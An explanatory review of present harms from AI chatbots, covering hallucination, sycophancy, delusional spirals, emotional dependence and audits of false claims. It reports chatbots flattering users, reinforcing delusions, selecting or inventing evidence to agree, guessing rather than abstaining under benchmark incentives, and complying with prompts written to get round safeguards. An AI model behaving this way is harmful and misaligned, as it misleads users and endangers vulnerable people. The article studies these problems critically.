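# Present harms from AI chatbots: false information, emotional damage, and which users are hurt

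## What counts as a present harm from a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network that a company first trains on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to answer users. Some companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika or Character.AI, which play a friend, a partner or an invented character. The two kinds overlap in use, because many people also confide in general-purpose chatbots.

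OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In the United States, about half of adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, and many users report turning to them for emotional or mental health support. With this many users, even a rare harm can affect many people. If chatbots seriously harmed one in 100,000 weekly users, 12,000 of OpenAI's users would be hurt, but a trial with a thousand volunteers would almost certainly find no cases.

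Researchers look for two broad kinds of harm from chatbots. The first is false information, often caused by hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. The second is emotional harm, such as reinforcing a delusion or encouraging a dependence that displaces other relationships. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user regardless of the truth, can contribute to both.

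Concern about these harms predates today's chatbots. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences back into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it, and later wrote that even brief exposure could bring on delusional thinking in quite normal people. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot, Tay, within a day of its launch, after users had coaxed it into racist and abusive posts. In February 2023 the company's Bing chatbot, under the persona "Sydney", told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then capped the length of conversations. A few weeks later the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had spent about six weeks discussing his fears about the climate with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot.

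These stories, often told together, establish very different things. Tay's posts were vile, but nobody traced a lasting injury to them. The journalist wrote that he had trouble sleeping. A man in Belgium died, and no outsider can say what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Observed risks and recorded incidents

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper published five months before the release of ChatGPT, was an early attempt to sort such cases. It divided twenty-one risks into observed risks, which had already appeared in language models, and anticipated risks, which had not yet appeared but seemed likely enough to merit attention. The observed risks included false and misleading information and material harm from bad medical or legal advice. The anticipated risks included users seeing a chatbot as something like a person,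 trusting it too much and relying on it unsafely.

"Observed" is a weaker word here than it looks, because Weidinger and colleagues had observed how models behaved, not people being injured. Their evidence of material harm from bad advice included a chatbot built on the model GPT-3 that endorsed suicide when a group of medical practitioners asked it about a fictitious patient. The chatbot's answer was real and alarming, but no patient received it. Another example was a hypothetical driver who follows false information about traffic law in a new country and crashes. Weidinger and colleagues reasonably inferred from the models' behaviour that people could be injured.

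They also expected anticipated risks to become observed ones over time, and something like that has happened with unsafe reliance. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used their taxonomy as the starting point for its own categories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, now applies those categories to its entries. Its *Incident 1106* gathers news reports from 2025 of chatbots that allegedly reinforced users' delusions, and an automatic classifier filed the entry under "overreliance and unsafe use".

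Governments usually use terms from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. Misinformation falls under rights, though a wrong medical answer might seem to belong under health. An incident that leads to a death is a serious incident. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms, such as a near miss.

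The word "indirectly" makes the definition very broad. A chatbot's contribution to a death might be a few sentences among thousands, and Perset and Aranda set no minimum. The number of people in an incident also varies. One entry in the OECD's automated monitor of news reports, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*, treats a study of 19 people's chats as a single incident. An AI system wrote the entry's justification, and the OECD asks readers not to take the monitor's entries as its official view. Incident 1106 likewise covers several unconnected people. Incident counts therefore don't measure how many people were involved, and a rise in them may partly reflect increased press coverage.

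### From a bad answer to lasting harm

A bad output, a user's exposure to it, a change in the user's belief or mood, and lasting harm are separate things. For example, a chatbot might state the wrong dose of a children's medicine. If only a researcher's script asks the question, there is a bad output but no user is exposed to it. A parent who asks and reads the answer has been exposed, but may doubt it and call a pharmacist. If the parent believes the answer, their belief has changed, but harm occurs only if the child takes that dose and falls ill.

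Some cases drop out at every step, and the share varies with the subject and the setting. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) gives the example of false text, which may pose a high risk when somebody wants political information and perhaps a low one in creative writing. These losses matter because most research methods cover only part of the sequence. An audit, in which researchers ask chatbots a fixed set of questions and grade the answers, measures outputs. An experiment can detect a change of belief. Medical records show illness, but they seldom include what the chatbot wrote.

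It is debatable whether a false belief is itself a harm. Weidinger and colleagues listed false belief separately from material harm, but held that a false belief may by itself threaten a person's autonomy. On that view, a chatbot that misleads a voter about a candidate may harm the voter even before election day. This is defensible, but it counts nearly every falsehood that anybody believes as a harm, so the word covers both a wrong date for a battle and a hospital admission. A claim about "harm" from false information is hard to assess unless its author says whether it means false belief alone or material harm.

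Emotional damage fits the sequence less well. A user may gradually stop seeing friends even if their companion chatbot never produces a false or unkind sentence. An audit of single answers would find nothing wrong, because any harm would come from how much the user talks to the chatbot and what those conversations replace. Emotional damage is also harder to measure. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an explainer on its definitions, notes that psychological harms may be less tangible and harder to quantify than harms such as financial loss. A low mood recorded by a questionnaire straight after a chat may also be gone by morning.

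### Which users

Discussions of who gets hurt often blur unsophisticated users with vulnerable ones. An unsophisticated user has little education, subject knowledge or familiarity with AI. A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness, isolation or crisis makes harm more likely or more severe. A software engineer in the early stages of mania is vulnerable but not unsophisticated, while a contented retired farmer who has never used a chatbot may be the reverse. Lessons in how chatbots work might protect the farmer but do little for the engineer. Vulnerability also comes and goes, and a bereavement or a run of sleepless nights can bring it on.

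A group's risk is also easily confused with its share of all the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in a hundred is vulnerable, and that 1 in 100 vulnerable users comes to harm, compared with 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, 100 vulnerable people and 990 others would be harmed. Vulnerable users would face ten times the risk but account for only about 9% of the cases.

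In general, if a group makes up a fraction *p* of users and its members run *r* times the risk of everyone else, its share of the harm is

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

For 1% of users to bear half of all the harm, *r* has to reach 99. A ratio that high is conceivable for a rare and severe outcome such as psychosis, but much less so for believing a false news story, where ordinary users may be nearly as exposed as anyone. The claim that chatbots harm mainly the vulnerable could therefore be true of some kinds of harm but not others, and a study that reports only relative risk can't show which.

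### The dispute over present and future harm

The study of present harm has become part of a dispute about priorities. Some researchers and executives warn that advanced AI could one day escape human control and even cause human extinction. Critics answer that these warnings draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. The journal *Nature* urged, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that the schools of thought most concerned with the far future "receive outsized resources" because their ideas suit Silicon Valley.

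In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. As they reconstruct it, such talk feeds hype and investment, gives technology executives the lead in policy debates, lets companies frame discussion around the future, and turns legislators towards systems that do not yet exist. They found little support for these causal claims. They argue that the success of ChatGPT explains the surge of investment more simply, and that executives have dominated policy debates in other industries without any talk of extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conceded that some trade-offs are possible, since work on present and future risks may call for different technical measures. Risto Uuk works at the Future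 of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, and a handful of laws is weak evidence about where research money goes.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) directly tests the effect on the public's attention through three online survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate risks or its benefits; a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later studies, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

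The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first study it rose by 0.18 points. The second study gives the critics some support, because people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses (adjusted *P* = 0.051), and the third and largest study found no such drop. In every group in the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

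That is decent evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response on the forum LessWrong, generalizes the point in its title, and Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate should not be "either-or". But the experiments recorded what people thought just after reading a few headlines, while critics such as AlgorithmWatch are mostly complaining about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, makes the same distinction, treating the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

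There is also a case for including both present harms and future catastrophes in AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a field which admits only future catastrophes will overlook how continuous those are with smaller harms, and may let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Chatbots that mislead or flatter their users seem to be a fair example of this continuity.

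### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on general-purpose AI, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. This second edition narrowed its scope to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities". It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, and pointed to a United Nations panel that could take up such broader concerns. It still covered emotional dependence on chatbots. The focus on the frontier therefore excluded some present harms from the report, but not those that arise in conversation.

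They are fairly confident about emotional dependence, finding evidence that some users have developed a pathological dependence on chatbots or are at risk of it. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, and other studies that link signs of dependence to heavy use. They call the evidence on companion chatbots early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect on dependence or social health.

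Bengio and colleagues are even more cautious about mental illness. Press reports describe isolated cases of psychosis or suicide in the context of chatbot use, but they see "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue". They attribute the weakness of the evidence to small samples, a lack of long-term studies and researchers' limited access to real conversations. Few people had been able to study the question properly by February 2026, so the lack of clear evidence does not show that chatbots are harmless. There is also evidence that specialist mental health chatbots can bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression.

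Bengio and colleagues also report that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead people to use chatbots more, and that chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people already prone to it. If both are true, researchers cannot tell by comparing heavy and light users whether chatbots mainly hurt the vulnerable or would hurt anyone who used them enough, because the heavy users will include more people who were already unwell. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to different amounts of use, or know how well they were before they started.

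## Theory: why chatbots state falsehoods and agree with their users

Hallucination and sycophancy both come largely from how companies train and test their chatbots, so every user encounters them. Whether a user ends up believing something false also depends on the user. Mathematical models of conversation can show how a user might come to believe something false, but not how often this happens.

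### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur across millions of examples, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If a person's birthday isn't in the training text, a model that has learned the form of statements about birthdays will still produce a date, and it will almost always be wrong.

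They make this precise by linking two tasks, producing valid statements and telling them apart from errors. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort it by whether the model gives each statement a high or a low probability. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is how often the model's own statements are false, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements it could make. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. The middle term, |V|/|E|, is also small for birthdays, because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. Where facts follow no pattern, sorting valid statements from erroneous ones is little better than guessing, so close to half are sorted wrongly and the error rate has to be close to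 100%.

A related result gives a rough minimum error rate for facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, say in an obituary, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much was missing from the sample.

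A finished chatbot could still avoid hallucinating by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think hallucination persists through the later training, which is partly meant to reduce it, because of how the field grades its models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary, uses the example of a model asked for a birthday it has not learned. The model has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point if it guesses and no chance if it says it doesn't know.

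Suppose that two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. The first replies "I don't know" 40 times and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right and scores 70, but it has also stated 30 falsehoods. If each wrong answer cost a point, the second model would score only 40 and the first would win. In general, if a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess that has probability *p* of being right earns on average

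*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which beats the zero for abstaining only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, any chance at all is worth taking. With a penalty of 3, a guess pays only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Two OpenAI models behave much like the pair in this example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the paper. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2% for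 o4-mini.

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". As a simple remedy, they tried having a model answer twice and withhold its answer if the two replies disagreed. On GPT-5 this cut wrong answers from about 44% to about 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a company that judged the remedy by accuracy would reject it. They propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

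The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the causal claim is less certain. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but not that any company dropped a remedy because of it. The example of GPT-5-mini suggests that a developer can train a model to abstain despite the leaderboards. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the explanation is convenient for the company because it blames shared benchmarks rather than OpenAI's own decisions about what to reward.

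If the theory is right, hallucinations should be most common for obscure facts, which users are also least able to check. Few of the people who would notice a wrong capital city would also notice a wrong date in the life of a minor official. General education would therefore offer limited protection, although expert knowledge of the subject should help.

### How training on approval produces agreement

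The usual explanation of sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can magnify such a preference.

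An idealised version of the training multiplies each reply's original probability by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* is how hard the company optimises for reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing replies earn enough extra reward to double their weight relative to other replies. Agreement then rises to 46%. If the company doubles *β*, the weight goes from two to four and agreement rises to 63%, even though the raters' preference for agreement has not changed.

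Under the same formula, sycophancy falls wherever the reward model scores correction above agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model produce several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

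So training on approval pushes a chatbot to agree with a large minority of users' mistakes, at least with these reward models. The ones that companies use privately may differ. Even so, a model trained with human feedback was more sycophantic overall than its counterpart without that training.

Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes make sycophancy worse when users rate the answers to their own questions. They haven't tested this, but such ratings contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy.

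### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model uncritically praised almost any idea and even supported "outright delusions". By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

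OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could worsen sycophancy in some cases.

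The new version had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released the update based on the users' reaction. A trial that mostly measures whether people like a chatbot is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

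OpenAI's account is probably the most direct public evidence of this mechanism, but it is a company's description of its own mistake. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed because several changes were released together. The company acknowledged that the model had been fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, but gave no figures for people harmed. The rollback did not remove the underlying problem, since OpenAI's staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update.

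Better feedback might not be enough to remove sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that gets no reward for agreement itself and only wants its model to look as reliable as advertised. Users sometimes check the answers. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to shade some answers towards what users already believe. If they check all answers at the same rate, its best policy is to exaggerate away from those beliefs. This is pure theory, but it gives a reason to expect some sycophancy even with perfectly impartial raters.

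### A model of delusional spirals

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether a chatbot that agrees too readily could lead even a rational person into a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief step by step. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. She wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Vaccines are safe in the simulation, and she starts out giving each claim a 50% probability. Each round of conversation has four steps.

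1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she takes that side 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as news items. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false claim.
3. The chatbot chooses its reply. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, inventing evidence if need be. Otherwise it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two items at random.
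4. The user treats the reply as evidence and updates her belief.

The number π is therefore the chatbot's sycophancy rate. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 measurements of 50% to 70% in leading models.

A "naive" user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. She believes it has a 3/5 chance of supporting the false claim if the claim is true and a 2/5 chance if it isn't, so each supporting reply multiplies the odds she gives the claim by 1.5, and each opposing reply divides them by 1.5. If she starts from even odds, her confidence in the false claim reaches 77% when supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by three, 98.9% when they outnumber them by 11, and 99.2% when they outnumber them by 12. Chandra and colleagues count a spiral as "catastrophic" once her confidence passes 99%, which represents the point at which she might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling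 a vaccination.

With an impartial chatbot she will almost never get there, because only 40% of its replies support the false claim. The chance that such replies ever get 12 ahead is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. Sycophancy changes this by tying the replies to her own opinion. If *q* is her current confidence in the false claim, the chance that the next reply supports it is

π*q* + 0.4(1 − π).

This passes one half when *q* is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π. For a chatbot that is sycophantic half the time, the tipping point is 60%. One false reply moves her from 50% to exactly 60%, and a second moves her to 69%, after which the conversation will on average move her further from the truth. Two identical users can therefore end up certain of opposite things, depending largely on the first few replies they get.

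Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. Among naive users, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common at a rate of 0.1 than with an impartial chatbot, and at a rate of 1 they occurred in half of all conversations. At that rate, the chatbot's replies contain no information about vaccines, and the user becomes convinced of whichever opinion she voiced first.

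A chatbot that stated random falsehoods, regardless of the user's opinion, also produced some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero.

### Truthful chatbots and informed users

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence made spirals rarer among naive users but did not eliminate them. Their "factual" sycophant can only choose which true item to report. When a user voices the false opinion and the chatbot has two items to choose from, the chance that at least one supports her is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot that reports one item at random. Among these users, spirals were still significantly above the baseline at a sycophancy rate of 0.1.

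The simulated chatbot also had only two facts to choose from. Under the same assumptions, a chatbot with ten could find a true one that supports the false claim more than 99% of the time. Real chatbots can draw on far more than ten, so the simulation may well understate how much a chatbot can mislead a trusting user by selecting true facts.

The other remedy is to warn the user. An "informed" user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often it is sycophantic, so she has to estimate that rate, π, from the conversation. She fared much better than an uninformed user. Spirals were still significantly more common than the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but they declined from 0.6 upwards because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. Sycophantic chatbots that kept to facts did more damage to informed users than those that invented things.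 Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title makes this sound worse than it is. The naive user reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and the 50% figure applies to her. The informed user's assumptions are correct, and an ideal reasoner with correct assumptions who reaches 99% confidence will be wrong only about one time in a hundred. So the informed user's rate of catastrophic spirals, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, can't be much above 1%. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters with so many users.

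In this model, people are at risk mostly because they don't know how chatbots behave, which would suggest that unsophisticated users are more at risk. Real cases fit the model less neatly. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

### Why the simulation cannot give a rate for real people

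Chandra and colleagues chose their numbers "arbitrarily", though they aimed for plausible ones, and they report that the general pattern does not depend much on the exact values, though the rates do. A user who starts out more confident of the truth spirals less often, and the starting point of 50% suits a disputed question much better than an outlandish one. Someone who sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that she is living in a false universe would need a surplus of 29 confirming replies, instead of the 12 needed from a 50% start. She would also hardly ever voice the idea, so a chatbot that echoed her opinions would nearly always be repeating the truth. Something else would have to make the belief seem likely before sycophancy could reinforce it. Illness, lack of sleep or a long stretch of role-play might do that. If so, vulnerability matters even in a model built to show that rational people are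 at risk.

The simulated user also has no friends, doctor or newspaper to consult, and the hundredth reply persuades her as much as the first. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems too strong, at least for the naive ones, since a real person can disregard the chatbot or ask somebody else. The simulation shows that a user can spiral without being stupid or ill. Nobody has measured its inputs in real people, so it can't be used to estimate what share of users spiral.

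Experiments have begun to test the first link, from agreement to belief. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, start from the similar idea that if all the evidence a person sees has been picked to fit her current theory, she grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. They gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle in which the player has to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery of the rule and inflated confidence about as much as one explicitly told to be sycophantic.

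*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found, by contrast, that people made more similar choices after talking to an ordinary chatbot, even though its language was measurably sycophantic. They also became more confident, and more accurate on questions that had a right answer. A more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but did not drive people apart on average. Differences between the tasks may partly explain why the two studies disagree. People solving the number puzzle need evidence that their theory is wrong, which an agreeable chatbot is unlikely to supply, but a chatbot answering an ordinary factual question can flatter the user and still give the right answer.

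### Feedback in real conversations

Neither experiment produced anything close to a delusion, and inducing one would be unethical. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a statistical model to the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label each of 390,447 messages according to whether it endorsed a delusion, and measured how well earlier messages predicted later ones.

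In their model, each delusional message makes both speakers more likely to endorse delusions in later messages, and this effect fades with each turn. The log-odds that a message endorses a delusion equal the speaker's baseline plus whatever remains of the effects of earlier messages. The user and the chatbot can each influence themselves and each other, which gives four routes of influence. Each route has its own initial strength and half-life, the number of turns it takes for the effect to halve.

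| Route of influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average influence over the conversations (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect nearly disappeared within a few turns. The chatbot's effect on the user started out weaker and became the stronger of the two after about two turns. By far the largest average influence was the chatbot's on itself. After it sent one delusional message, the odds that it would send another roughly tripled (an increase of 1.09 log-odds).

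The simulated chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' study chooses each reply afresh, so it does not try to stay consistent with its earlier replies. If Mehta and colleagues are right, a chatbot that stopped mirroring its user could still sustain a delusion through such consistency. They recommend testing both whether chatbots avoid bad replies and whether they can recover after giving one.

They also fitted a version of the model in which the chatbot echoed users' delusions but had no influence on them, and it fitted significantly worse. With so many messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant, so the estimated sizes of the effects are more informative. Timing is also weaker evidence than an experiment. If a user's mania was worsening over an evening, delusional messages from both sides would become more frequent together, and the chatbot's messages might seem to cause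 the user's.

The labels are imperfect too. At least two of three human raters disagreed with the classifier on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional, and the raters agreed only moderately with each other. All 19 people had already had relatively severe episodes, and many came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The study has no logs from people who discussed strange ideas with a chatbot and came to no harm, so it can't show who is likely to enter a spiral, though it can describe how one continues.

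## Audits of factual answers on news, elections and health

Auditors have reported failure rates from under 5% to 90% for chatbots' answers. Much of this spread seems to come from what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure, though chatbots also differ from one another and change from year to year.

### NewsGuard's tests with false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has been auditing major chatbots since 2024. Each round uses about ten false claims then spreading online. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, the researchers use three kinds of prompt: neutral questions about a claim, leading questions that assume it is true, and malicious prompts written to get round the chatbot's safeguards, as a propagandist might try to do.

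*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that in NewsGuard's June 2025 audit, 11 chatbots gave 330 answers, of which 94 repeated a false claim, 198 debunked it and 38 were non-responses. The falsehood that the most chatbots repeated was that China had secretly flown a military cargo plane into Iran during that month's war with Israel. Six of the 11 stated it as fact when NewsGuard asked whether flight-tracking data showed such flights. The tracking company and the airline both denied the claim, but Britain's *Telegraph* and an Australian news site had already carried the story, so people who relied on those outlets could have come to believe it too.

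NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same year, so debunks must also have risen, from 51% to 65%. Among questions the chatbots answered, the share of answers repeating the falsehood rose from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling. NewsGuard's press release (2025) also gave a "fail rate" that counts refusals as failures, and this fell from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes these changes to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about current events but also exposed them to unreliable sites, including Russian propaganda.

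The results vary widely from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims 28% of the time in June 2025 and 20% in July. The rate then rose to 35% in August. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of a little over 28% in January 2026. Part of the rise between the two Augusts may therefore reflect which claims were circulating at the time.

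Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each one answers only about 30 prompts per round. The technology news site The Decoder listed the scores for August 2025, which ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, with ChatGPT at 40%. Claude's 10% amounts to three answers. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in finding errors, because it markets its data to AI developers as a way to prevent them.

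### How the wording of a question changes the result

NewsGuard's headline rate is an average over three kinds of prompt, so it can hide large differences between them. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that repeated false claims in response to 5% of neutral prompts, 20% of leading ones and 80% of malicious ones would score 35% overall.

Malicious prompts raise the failure rate because they ask for a falsehood, so a chatbot fails by complying. In a separate test of voice chatbots, *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) found that ChatGPT's voice mode produced false claims on request 45% of the time and Google's Gemini Live 50% of the time, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined. People who make such requests usually know the claim is false, so any harm falls on those who hear or read the result later.

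NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts as realistic, since some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe and propagandists use them to produce falsehoods in bulk. Including both kinds of prompt is reasonable for a test of safeguards, but a rate that includes malicious prompts overestimates how often chatbots mislead the person asking.

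Leading questions cause errors in a different way, by supplying a false premise that the chatbot may accept and build on. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. For two weeks in February 2026, an AI model wrote 150 multiple-choice questions a day from that day's BBC reporting in six languages, and the researchers put them to six chatbots with web search switched on. The chatbots answered 88% correctly on average.

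They also used questions about four days of English-language news with one detail altered, so that each rested on a false premise. For example, the BBC had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead, with 53% and "Insufficient information to answer" among the answer options.

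| Chatbot | False premises noticed | Altered questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered questions. When the questions contained a mistake, GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing among six options. Grok often found the right facts without mentioning the mistake, whereas Claude often spotted the mistake but still chose a wrong option. A user would probably be safer with a chatbot that flags the mistake, even if its final answer is wrong, because the warning gives them a reason to check.

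Each chatbot received only 100 altered questions, which an AI model had written to mislead. Suzgun and colleagues treat the results as suggestive, not as a measure of how chatbots perform in everyday use. People misremember names and mix up events, but nobody knows how often their mistakes are as awkward as the ones in these questions.

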